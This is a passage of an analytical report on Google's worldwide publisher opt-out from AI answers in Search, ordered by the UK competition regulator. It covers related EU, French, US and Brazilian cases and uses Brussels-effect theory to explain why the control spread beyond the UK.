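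It is unclear whether the UK order would treat a deal that requires a publisher not to opt out as a permitted agreement or as a banned attempt to stop the publisher from using the controls. The Ohio newspaper might not be able to rely on that ban at all in a dispute about answers shown in the US.

Agarwal and Sen expect licensing to favour large publishers, because small ones lack the bargaining power to get a deal. They also doubt that fees can replace visits, which help a publisher win subscribers and learn what its readers want. A fee based on the number of citations would not compensate publishers for most of that value.

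### Bargaining power or an empty choice

A CMA spokesperson told Digiday that the order strengthens publishers' bargaining power. EMARKETER's *Google’s UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty* calls the control a low-risk way to test what AI traffic is worth, since Google has promised not to lower the ranking of sites that opt out. The illustration partly supports this. If AI answers send a site few visits, the site loses little by opting out, so Google has more reason to believe that it would.

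However, Google has little reason to care if a typical site refuses. The Decoder argues that Google can offer the choice at little risk because most sites have no alternative to Google. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, told Digiday that the right was almost unusable without click data. He also feared that Google would present low take-up as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. The click figures have since weakened his first point. His second still holds, because the collective-action problem would be expected to keep take-up low even if every publisher disliked AI answers.

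Bannister compared the control to "a light switch while keeping the power plant running". He wanted publishers to be able to stop Google from using their pages to write AI answers and to train its models. This criticism is partly mistaken, because the new control covers AI answers within Search and Google-Extended is meant to cover training. His doubt about whether anyone would use the control has proved better founded.

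The opt-out probably gives leverage to publishers whose content is hard to replace, and more now that it applies in every country. The Financial Times, for example, could withhold its reporting from Google's AI answers in New York as well as London. A typical recipe or travel site gains almost no leverage unless many competitors opt out too.

A publisher that owns two similar sites can now test how many visits from Google it would lose by opting out when its competitors do not. It could opt one site out for a month, keep the other in, and compare how visits to each change. The test would not show what the publisher might gain if its competitors opted out too.

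## How regulators and courts elsewhere have responded

No regulator or court outside the UK appears to have ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI answers. A US judge refused to do so in September 2025. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, is still investigating. In the summer of 2026, it asked publishers whether the control Google had built under pressure from the UK would meet their concerns.

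### The EU investigation

The Commission opened its case in December 2025, the month before the CMA published its draft. Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, reports that the Commission is examining whether Google distorts competition by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment. It is also concerned that publishers cannot refuse this use without losing access to Google Search. Google responded that the investigation "risks stifling innovation" in a highly competitive market. In February 2026 the European Publishers Council, which also gave evidence to the CMA, filed its own complaint with the Commission.

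The European Commission's case against Google rests on the EU's rules against abuse of a dominant position, so the Commission, unlike the CMA, has to show that Google broke the law before it can impose a remedy.

The EU does have a law closer to the UK regime, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms. The European Commission applied it to Google Search on 23 July 2026, finding in *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ranks its own services, such as flight search and shopping comparison, more favourably than it should. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, reports a fine of €460 million and notes that the finding leaves out AI Overviews for now. Publishers' complaints about AI answers therefore still depend on the slower, older law.

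The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for abusing a dominant position. Rijo puts the July fine at 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, which implies a maximum of about €35 billion in the AI case. A fine near that is very unlikely, since Google's EU antitrust fines over nearly two decades total a little more than €10 billion.

### How a UK control became a possible answer in Brussels

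Google's control works worldwide, so a German newspaper can use it to keep its content out of AI answers shown in Germany, where the UK order gives it no rights. This appears to address the half of the European Commission's case about publishers' ability to refuse, but it does not address the half about payment.

The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July, with replies due by 28 August. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission asked whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about the May redesign, which combined AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Reuters, the replies could determine the outcome of the case, and Google could face a fine if the opt-out does not resolve the Commission's concerns.

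Reuters calls the opt-out Google's "proposal". It isn't clear whether Google formally offered it to the Commission to settle the case or the Commission took up a public announcement. Google declined to comment and referred Reuters to its 3 June blog post.

The question about what would influence publishers is probably the more useful one, because publishers might decline to opt out for very different reasons. A travel site may freely choose to stay in because AI answers send it valuable visits, but a newspaper may stay in because it can't risk disappearing from the top of the page while its competitors remain there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, argues that an opt-out gives publishers little control if they can't use it without losing traffic. If most replies resemble the newspaper's, low take-up would count against Google.

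The replies have two weaknesses as evidence. Google finished releasing the control on 31 August, three days after the deadline, and didn't give site owners their click figures until 1 December. Many publishers were therefore predicting how they would use a setting they had barely seen, without knowing how many visits they would lose. Publishers that want payment also have a reason to tell the Commission that an opt-out is useless. Google's records of which European sites have opted out and how their traffic changed would be better evidence, and the Commission could ask for them.

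The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, a year after it opened the case. The CMA took longer than that, about 17 months, to get from the start of its first Google investigation to the publisher order.

### The French launch and two complaints

Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026, well after the UK and the US had them. By then, site owners outside the UK had begun to see the opt-out control in Search Console. Neither Google nor the French publishers seem to have publicly linked the control to the launch. The control may have removed an obstacle to the launch, since Google could now tell French publishers that they were free to refuse, but the dates alone are weak evidence of this because Google was releasing the control everywhere that summer.

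Apig, an alliance of French general news publishers, made the first complaint within three weeks. It asked France's competition authority to make Google keep commitments it gave in 2022 under a payment agreement with French news publishers, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). The commitments concern what the French call neighbouring rights, a branch of copyright that covers the reuse of news extracts.

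*French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apig wants payment from Google. It has asked the French competition authority to follow its July decision against Meta, which required Meta to draw up a payment plan and return to negotiations with publishers. France is a promising place to seek payment because the authority has already fined Google over failed negotiations with publishers and established that it must negotiate in good faith and pay for the journalism it displays.

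The opt-out is a poor answer to this kind of complaint because neighbouring rights let a publisher refuse the use of its work or ask for a fee, and Google's control only lets it refuse. If the 2022 commitments cover AI answers, Google would still have to negotiate with a newspaper willing to appear in them. Otherwise, Google can argue that a newspaper unhappy with the terms is free to opt out. The authority will therefore have to decide how far the commitments, which predate AI Overviews, apply to them.

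The second complaint went to the Commission in Brussels. In a statement dated 29 October, five groups said they were submitting evidence gathered since the French launch (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The groups represent magazines, trade titles, independent news sites, other online publishers and digital marketing businesses. One of them, the magazine publishers' union, has 80 member companies with 220 online titles. Some of the businesses these groups represent probably have no neighbouring rights, so a competition complaint may be the only one open to them.

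Almost two months after Google finished giving every website the opt-out, the five groups said that Google uses publishers' content in features likely to replace visits to their sites, without giving them "any transparency or effective control". The groups may think opting out harms publishers too much to count as effective control, as some respondents told the CMA. They have not published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is.

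That evidence could still be unusually useful to the Commission. In the UK and the US, publishers spent about two years unable to leave AI Overviews without damaging their ordinary listings. In France, that period lasted no more than six weeks, from 22 July to 31 August, so almost everything the French groups have collected comes from a market in which publishers could opt out. If the groups can show heavy losses despite this, and explain why few of their members left, they would show that the opt-out does not solve the problem, which figures from before the control existed can't do.

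### Why a US judge rejected a publisher opt-out

The US government asked for an opt-out before the CMA did. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department and a group of states then proposed remedies. One would have given publishers more choice over how Google used their content, such as letting it index their pages but not train AI models on them.

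This went further than the UK order in one respect, because Google would have had to offer the choice separately for each product. Publishers might then have been able to opt out of AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews, although Google would surely have argued that both are parts of a single product.

Judge Mehta rejected the proposal on 2 September 2025, though he accepted much of the publishers' account in his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He wrote that their dependence on Google for traffic left them "caught between a rock and a hard place", and that Google-Extended did not let them opt out of AI Overviews.

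Mehta gave two main reasons for refusing the proposal. First, it lacked evidence. The court had heard about Google's existing controls, but no publisher had testified. Second, the remedy did not match the violation. Google had broken the law through contracts that made it the default search engine on the products of browser developers, device makers and mobile carriers, and its treatment of publishers was a different kind of conduct. He also called the proposal an improper attempt to impose "overly regulatory requirements".

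Neither reason implies that an opt-out would be unworkable or undesirable. The CMA faced neither obstacle, because dozens of publishers answered its consultation and UK law did not require it to tie the rule to a past offence. The same proposal could fail in the US and succeed in the UK largely because the two authorities were answering different legal questions.

Mehta also rejected a second publisher remedy, which would have banned exclusive content deals and clauses guaranteeing Google terms at least as good as its rivals'. The plaintiffs had not identified any exclusive deals. An economist testifying for Google said that in this market "everybody's working with everybody else".

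The plaintiffs in the American case also wanted a general ban on retaliation, which would have protected anyone who used an option created by the judgment, including publishers that opted out. Mehta found it too vague and said the plaintiffs had no examples of retaliation. The UK ban is narrower and covers only specific conduct, such as ranking a publisher's pages lower.

The plaintiffs also wanted a worldwide rule against evading the judgment. Mehta criticised that scope because the case concerned only the US market. If he had approved a publisher opt-out, he might well have limited it to the US, much as the CMA limited its main duties to answers shown in the UK.

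### The publishers' own lawsuits

Publishers and other content companies have also sued Google, so far without success. In March 2026 Mehta dismissed a case brought by the newspaper publishers Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers. On 30 September he dismissed two more, one by Chegg, an education technology company, and one by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*.

Penske sued Google in September 2025, alleging that Google would include its sites in search results only if it could also use their articles in AI summaries. It also alleged that Google would have had to pay for the articles without this leverage. British publishers made a similar complaint to the CMA.

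久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, a Japanese trade report, summarises why the claims failed:

| Claim | What the companies argued | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | Google gave search traffic only in return for content it could use in AI answers | They had not shown an agreement |
| Tying | Google made publishers accept AI use to get search listings | They had not shown two separate products |
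| Attempted monopolisation | Google was trying to extend its power into another market | They had defined the market too vaguely |
| State-law claims | Google also broke state law | The court did not consider them |

The lack of an agreement between Google and publishers drew the most attention. Publishers often describe the relationship as a bargain in which they let Google copy their pages in exchange for readers. In *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*, Bryant (2026) quotes Mehta's answer that "an expectation is not an agreement" and is simply how a search engine works.

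The CMA had treated Google's AI services and its traditional search engine as two products, but Penske and Chegg failed to establish a similar distinction for their tying claim under US antitrust law, at least as they had argued it.

Mehta added that the court was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that Congress or regulators might be better placed to help them, according to Rao (2026) in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) reports that the judge views antitrust law as no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology.

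Google's opt-out probably had little to do with this result. Mehta was deciding whether complaints filed in 2025, before the opt-out existed, described a violation of the law. The press accounts of the ruling don't mention the opt-out.

Penske's federal case is over unless an appeals court revives it. Penske could presumably still take its state-law claims to a state court, since Mehta did not rule on them. Other publishers could try a different federal theory. Singh (2026) points out in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* that the three dismissals rejected the companies' particular arguments and did not settle whether Google's conduct is lawful.

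Singh proposes a case based on monopsony, the power of a dominant buyer over its suppliers. On this view, Google is the buyer of publishers' content, and its power lets it take that content without paying. Singh thinks the government is better equipped than private companies to bring such a novel case. A new case would also avoid the mismatch that defeated the opt-out in 2025, because the alleged violation would be the treatment of publishers itself.

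The worldwide control gives Google a defence that it did not have when Penske sued. Google can now argue that any publisher unhappy with being paid nothing can withhold its content and keep its search listing. This would not defeat a monopsony claim outright, because a sole buyer still has power over sellers who can refuse, as long as it can get enough from other sellers. But a court would have to look closely at how much each side loses when a publisher refuses, which makes the case harder to prove than when publishers had no practical way to refuse. The defence is much weaker for the period before the summer of 2026, so it would do less damage to a claim for past losses.

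### Brazil's investigation

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has been examining Google's use of news for longer than the CMA has. It began in 2019 with the article extracts in Google's search results, and effectively shelved the matter in 2024 for lack of evidence that Google had harmed competition. CADE changed its view because of AI answers, and in April 2026 it decided to move to a full administrative proceeding, in which it can demand evidence and ultimately impose fines or other remedies.

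According to Cousins, CADE will examine whether Google is using its dominance in search to gain a similar position in AI answers, harming the news organisations whose work supplies those answers. It will also examine how far Google uses journalism in its summaries without agreed payment. CADE says this may amount to exploitative abuse, in which a dominant company imposes unfair terms on those who depend on it. Google said the decision reflected a "misunderstanding" of how its products work.

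The opt-out is a weaker answer to a claim of exploitative abuse than to a complaint about forced participation, because terms can be unfair even when the weaker party is free to walk away, if walking away would be ruinous. But Brazilian case law in this area is less settled than the EU's, as the Rio de Janeiro lawyer Simone Lahorgue Nunes told Cousins, so it is difficult to predict how much weight CADE will give the opt-out. CADE opened the full proceeding about six weeks before Google announced the opt-out, and will now have to assess different facts.

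### What the worldwide control changes for these authorities

The table shows where each case stood in early December 2026 and what Google's control leaves unresolved.

| Authority | Stage | What the control leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Investigation open; questionnaire replies received | Payment, and whether publishers can afford to opt out |
| French competition authority | Complaint filed in August | Payment under the 2022 commitments |
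| US court, government search case | Publisher opt-out rejected in 2025 | Any duty to keep offering the control |
| US court, publishers' lawsuits | Three cases dismissed in 2026 | Past losses and payment |
| CADE, Brazil | Full proceeding since April | Payment, and whether Google's terms are unfair |

The clearest change is that the Commission and CADE no longer need to spend months establishing that Google can keep a site out of AI answers without removing it from Search, because Google now runs that control for every website in the world. This shows only that the existing control is feasible, so Google could still argue about the cost of finer choices by page, country or AI feature.

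The CMA compared its order with a situation in which publishers had only Google's older tools. The Commission would have to assume that publishers already have the opt-out, so a new order would bring them much less immediate benefit, and Google can argue that a binding rule is unnecessary.

Google's worldwide opt-out weakens the argument that publishers elsewhere urgently need an order. It also weakens Google's best objection, because requiring the company to keep doing what it already does would add little to its compliance costs. The remaining reasons for an order would be to make the opt-out permanent, to allow verification, and to secure duties such as reporting clicks and attributing sources, which Google might otherwise drop outside the UK.

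### Why payment is becoming the main dispute

The EU and Brazilian cases have involved payment from the start, and Apig's complaint in France is entirely about it. Payment is likely to become a larger part of the dispute now, because the opt-out covers consent but not price. The CMA postponed any payment rule until it could see whether the opt-out helped publishers bargain.

Other authorities can wait for the same evidence. Those that doubt the opt-out will help have some reason to act sooner, because few publishers seem willing to opt out alone. A regulator could order Google to negotiate, as the French authority did with Meta, without first deciding what an article is worth. But Google would still be free to stop using a newspaper's reports, and it might turn to cheaper sources if it had to pay for them. An order that also made Google keep using the newspaper would be far more intrusive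 than anything in the UK.

Google is meanwhile voluntarily paying some publishers. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports that the payments depend on how much a publisher's content contributes to AI answers in Search and other products. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google was quietly expanding a "pay-per-value" scheme by September, though some critics were sceptical of it.

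These deals could affect the French and EU cases in much the same way as the opt-out. They show that Google can measure and price a publisher's contribution, which makes it harder to claim that payment is impractical. Google can also cite them to argue that a market is forming without the need for regulators. That argument would be more convincing if the terms were public and available to small publishers. The deals cover about 100 publishers, a tiny share of those whose pages Google uses.

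### Turning a voluntary control into a binding one

An authority that relies on Google's voluntary control cannot enforce it. If Google stopped offering the control in Brazil, or took a month to remove excluded sites' pages from its AI answers, CADE would have to show that the change itself broke Brazilian competition law, or use its open proceeding to seek a remedy. The US court could do even less, because its judgment against Google does not require the company to offer publishers a choice.

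EU competition law lets the Commission close a case by making a company's commitments legally binding, without deciding whether the company broke the law. The Commission can then fine the company if it breaks them. If Google offered its opt-out control as a commitment, publishers in the EU would get much of the protection that the order gives publishers in the UK, and Google would have to change very little.

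Google would give up little by committing to keep its existing switch, which is also the best reason for the Commission to ask for more. A commitment limited to the switch would not cover payment, and without a finding of abuse, publishers would find it harder to sue for past losses. The Commission could use the case to seek things the UK order lacks, such as separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or a duty to negotiate over fees. Settling for the switch alone would mainly protect against Google withdrawing it, and Google has given no sign that it plans to.

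## Earlier national rules that spread worldwide and ones that stayed local

Google had applied a UK competition remedy worldwide before. In February 2022 it gave the CMA a set of commitments about online advertising, which it promised to follow in every country. The CMA released it from them in October 2025, more than two years before they were due to expire. Other companies have limited similar changes to the country or region that required them. The best-known theory of why some rules spread explains most of these cases, but only partly explains Google's opt-out control.

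### When a company follows one jurisdiction's rule everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), which seeks to explain how the EU shapes business outside its borders without treaties or help from other governments. Companies must follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and many then follow the same rules elsewhere. They might prefer laxer rules, but they would lose more by giving up European sales or running two versions of a product. The idea builds on the "California effect", in which companies that had to meet California's strict environmental standards applied them to everything they made.

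Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions:

- The jurisdiction's market is too valuable for companies to give up. What matters is its share of a company's sales, weighed against the cost of adapting. EU recycling rules for cars had little effect on US carmakers, which sold almost no cars there, but they did affect Japanese and Korean ones.
- Its regulators have the expertise and legal powers to enforce the rules.
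- It prefers strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers rarely emigrate to escape a food safety law, but investors can take their money elsewhere.
- The company finds it impossible, or not worth the cost, to divide its product or conduct by country.

Conditions such as market size and enforcement can make a company comply inside the jurisdiction. Whether it also complies elsewhere depends on how hard its product is to divide, which *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) describes as the condition most important to the analysis. The obstacle can be legal, since two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. It can be technical, as when engineers build privacy protection into the basic design of a service. It can also be economic,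 when making two versions would lose the savings from making one. Some companies could divide their products but don't, because they want a single global brand or don't want customers elsewhere to feel less well treated.

A rule can also spread because other governments copy it. Bradford calls this the de jure Brussels effect, and she calls voluntary compliance by companies the de facto Brussels effect. Voluntary compliance can lead to copying, because a company that already follows a strict rule may lobby its own government to impose it on domestic competitors. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that the EU uses access to its market to get its rules adopted by countries whose people had no say in them. But a copied law gives people in the country that copies it rights they can enforce, which voluntary compliance does not.

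### The Privacy Sandbox commitments

The closest precedent for the opt-out control also involves Google and the CMA. Google planned to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and replace them with new tools, which it called the Privacy Sandbox. Cookies are small pieces of data that websites store in a visitor's browser. Third-party cookies come from a domain other than the one the person is visiting, and advertising companies use them to recognise people as they move between sites. The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021 because it was concerned that Google would restrict tracking by its advertising rivals while keeping its own, and that newspapers and other publishers would earn less from advertising.

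Google offered commitments that June, and its *Our commitments for the Privacy Sandbox* promised to apply them globally if the CMA accepted them. The CMA accepted them on 11 February 2022. According to its press release, Google had to involve the CMA in designing and testing the tools, and could not favour its own advertising services. Google also had to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, to resolve any remaining concerns with the CMA. The commitments were to last six years.

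Google gave a reason for applying these commitments worldwide, which it did not do for the opt-out control. Malcolm and Bethell (2022), in *The path forward with the Privacy Sandbox*, wrote on the company's behalf that the commitments provided a "roadmap" for dealing with privacy and competition concerns. A more practical reason was probably that many of the commitments governed how Google developed a single set of tools for a browser used worldwide, and it could hardly have consulted the CMA on only the British part of their design. But it could have removed the cookies one country at a time, so part of even this remedy could have been limited to the UK.

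Andrea Coscelli, then the CMA's chief executive, said the case showed the regulator's "global role in shaping the behaviour of world-leading tech firms". But the remedy mattered only as long as Google planned to remove the cookies. In July 2024 Google decided to keep them and ask Chrome users whether to allow them. In April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt, and on 7 May it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments.

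All fifteen respondents to the consultation that followed opposed the release (CMA, 2025). Among other things, they feared that Google might later revive its plan or restrict tracking by other means. The CMA replied that it had no evidence that Google intended to do so, and that its own concerns had been about the removal of the cookies. It released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, after about three years and eight months. Google announced the same day that it was retiring several of the tools.

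The legal test for the release matters to anyone outside the UK who relies on a UK remedy. The CMA had to decide whether its competition concerns still arose, and it had defined those concerns in terms of UK markets. An American publisher could have objected to the release, but the test would not have covered harm to its American business.

Google had dropped the plan that the commitments covered, so it would be unfair to say it broke a worldwide promise. But if the CMA had misjudged the risk that Google would revive the plan, publishers abroad would have had no commitments of their own to rely on.

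### A charger that spread and changes that stayed local

The EU's common charger directive required new phones sold there to have a USB-C charging port from 28 December 2024. Apple had argued that the rule would hold back innovation, and after EU governments approved it, an executive there said the company had no choice but to comply. Apple switched to USB-C with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, more than a year early, and sold that design worldwide.

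Apple does vary its phones by country, and since 2022 the iPhones it sells in the US have had no SIM card tray. But a second charging port would also have required a second range of cables and accessories, and the ones travellers brought with them wouldn't have fit. The switch has lasted, and reversing it would now be expensive for Apple.

By contrast, Google refused to apply the "right to be forgotten" worldwide. This right lets people in the EU ask a search engine to remove certain links from results for their name. In 2015 the French data protection authority, CNIL, ordered Google to remove such links from its results worldwide. Google argued that no country should decide what people in another country can find. It offered instead to hide the links from users in the country where the request came from, whichever version of Google they used.

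CNIL fined Google €100,000, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the court ruled that EU law required removal across the EU but not worldwide, though national authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. A French court annulled the fine the next year. Google had therefore been varying search results by user location for about a decade before the CMA limited its order on the same basis.

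Apple also kept its response to the Digital Markets Act inside the EU. Since March 2024, people there have been able to install iPhone apps from stores other than Apple's. Apple said that the change exposed them to more malware and fraud. Extending it worldwide would also have put some of Apple's commission on app sales at risk. iPhone users in Japan got other app stores in December 2025 through a Japanese law on smartphone software, which took full effect that month.

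Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023 and modelled partly on an Australian law, was meant to make large platforms pay news publishers for links to their work. Meta responded in August 2023 by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram for users in Canada. It said that publishers chose to post their links and benefited from doing so, and that news was a small part of what its users saw. The block was still in place more than two years later. Google, which the law also covered, agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year.

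Meta avoided Canada's law by stopping the one activity that the law regulated, an option that Bradford's theory gives little attention to. Consumers could not move out of the law's reach, and Meta did not want to leave Canada.

Competition Policy International's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), by Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, lists more changes that companies made only in the EU. Microsoft made versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed how it listed rival shopping comparison sites. Meta offered Europeans a paid version of Facebook and Instagram without targeted advertising.

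The table compares the main cases with the opt-out control. The two middle columns are rough judgements because none of these companies has published its calculations.

| Case | How hard the change was to keep local | What the company stood to lose by extending it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Sandbox commitments | Hard for the design work, easier for removing cookies | Time, and some freedom over Chrome | Worldwide until the CMA released them |
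| Common charger | Hard | Control over its own connector | Worldwide |
| Removal of search results | Easy | Links in results everywhere, and an argument against similar demands | EU only |
| Other app stores on iPhones | Easy | Commission and control | EU, then Japan under its own law |
| Payment for news in Canada | Easy | Payments in many countries | Meta blocked news in Canada |
| Opt-out control | Easy | Little, if few sites leave | Worldwide |

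In the other cases, companies kept a change local if they could easily separate it by country and extended it worldwide if they couldn't. The opt-out control is an exception, because Google extended it worldwide even though it was easy to separate.

### The five conditions and the opt-out control

The UK's size makes it an unlikely source of global rules. It has less than 3% of the people who use AI Overviews, and its market for ordinary goods has had little influence on manufacturers. After leaving the EU, the UK created its own product safety mark, but it has had to keep accepting the EU's mark for most products. According to Competition Policy International, this was largely because many companies did not want a separate assessment for a relatively small market.

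The UK matters more to Google by revenue. UK firms' spending on Google search advertising is equivalent to roughly 4% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, and Google would not give up that much to avoid adding a setting to Search Console. Bradford's condition compares the value of the market with the cost of adapting, so a fairly small market can be large enough if complying costs little.

The UK order fits most of the other conditions well. The CMA has the staff and the powers to enforce it. No other authority had imposed such a rule, so it was the strictest of its kind. It applies to answers shown to people in the UK, so Google can't escape it by moving an office or a data centre. Google could have copied Meta and removed AI answers from its UK results, but that would have cost it much more than letting some sites opt out of them.

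All this explains why Google complied in the UK, but not why the control also works outside it, in places like Ohio. That depends on how hard the control was to separate by country, and a UK-only version would have been legal and inexpensive to build.

Google gave one hint that it disliked having separate versions. In its January 2026 post, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, Google warned that new controls must not lead to a "fragmented or confusing experience". This could be an argument against a separate UK version, but Google was talking about new controls in general. Its AI answers also already varied by country, and France didn't have them until July.

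The theory fits better if we treat divisibility as a matter of degree. Bradford says that a company will also standardise when a single version saves it more than it would gain from laxer rules elsewhere. Even counting avoided complaints and bad publicity, a single version of the opt-out control probably saved Google little. But Google may have had even less to gain from withholding the control elsewhere, because it could expect few sites to opt out.

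This version of the theory could explain almost anything, because nobody outside Google can measure *S* or *L*. Whatever Google had done, one could explain it afterwards by claiming that *S* or *L* was larger. The theory also seems to predict that companies will extend any change that few people use, and they don't. According to Competition Policy International, Microsoft's altered versions of Windows and Google's new shopping listings had very little take-up or made very little difference, and both stayed in the EU.

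Demand elsewhere may explain the difference. Few people outside Europe were asking for Windows without a media player, so Microsoft risked little by not selling it to them. Publishers in many countries did want an opt-out, and could have complained if it covered only UK answers. Meyers argues similarly that a company risks its reputation with consumers if it gives Europeans a better choice and withholds it from everyone else, but that a rule that annoys consumers gives the company a reason to confine the change to Europe. Most Google users will never notice that a site has opted out, so Google had little to fear from them and something to gain with publishers.

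This account is plausible, but it adds a good deal to Bradford's theory. Someone applying the five conditions in January 2026, knowing only that the UK was a small market and that Google could locate its users, would probably have predicted that Google would offer the control only in the UK.

### What other regulators can infer

A regulator that wants its rule to spread should consider what the company would lose abroad as much as what a local version would cost. Companies are most likely to extend the rules that cost them least. Google would be unlikely to extend a duty to pay publishers, because the bill would grow with every country it added. If France or Brazil makes Google pay for news in AI answers, publishers in Ohio should not expect to be paid as a result.

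The page-level control due in March 2027 will be a useful test of the theory. It should appeal to sites that would lose too much by withdrawing altogether, so Google may lose more content by extending it worldwide than it has with the site-wide switch. If Google extends it anyway, that would suggest it values a single system, or good relations with publishers, more than the theory implies.

Whether a rule spreads also depends on what it requires. A rule about how a company develops a single global product, like the Privacy Sandbox commitments, is hard to confine to one country, while a rule about what people see on a screen is easy to confine if the company knows where they are. The CMA's order is mostly of the second kind, but it also covers foreign publishers, which made a worldwide control a smaller step for Google. Another regulator could easily include foreign publishers in its own order.

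Regulators should be more cautious about expecting their rules to combine into a stricter standard. Bradford points out that when countries are strict about different things and a company can't divide its product, the company may end up following a combination stricter than any one country required. But Google can divide Search by country, so it could pay publishers in France, offer separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode in Germany, and give publishers in India neither.

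Companies may also be getting more willing to offer different versions of their products in different regions. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some US companies have responded to EU rules by redesigning only their European services, though it also finds signs that the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, may be recovering. A government that needs its publishers to have an opt-out would be safer passing a law than waiting for a company to extend one ordered by another country.

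### How long a voluntary extension lasts

Apple's new charging connector and Google's opt-out control have both spread worldwide, but Google could more easily reverse its change. It would only have to make its systems check where the user is before applying a site's choice, whereas Apple would have to redesign its phones and change its suppliers to bring back its old connector outside the EU. Google's worldwide release was surprising because a UK-only version would have been so easy to make.

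Google is probably least likely to end the worldwide extension while few sites use it. If thousands of large publishers opted out and AI answers in the US got noticeably worse, Google would have a stronger reason to limit the opt-out to the UK. A mass opt-out is also publishers' best hope of getting Google to pay them, but Google could respond by removing the option outside the UK.

If Google withdrew the control outside the UK, it would be putting articles back into AI answers after their publishers had expressly refused, while the European Commission and Brazil's competition authority were investigating it. That would attract much more attention than never offering the control. Small changes are a more realistic risk. Google could take longer to act on opt-outs outside the UK, or extend the control to a new AI feature only for UK users, and publishers might take months to notice.

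The extension also depends on what happens to the UK order. Google ended its Privacy Sandbox commitments by abandoning a plan, but it can't end this order that way because AI answers are already a central part of Search. Its products will keep changing, though, and the CMA has said it will watch for developments, such as greater use of AI agents, that affect whether the order is still appropriate.

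If the CMA proposed revoking the order for that reason, the Ohio newspaper could respond to the consultation, but the CMA would decide based mainly on what happens in the UK. If it revoked the order, Google could drop the control in both countries, unless an American law or court order had by then given the newspaper its own right.
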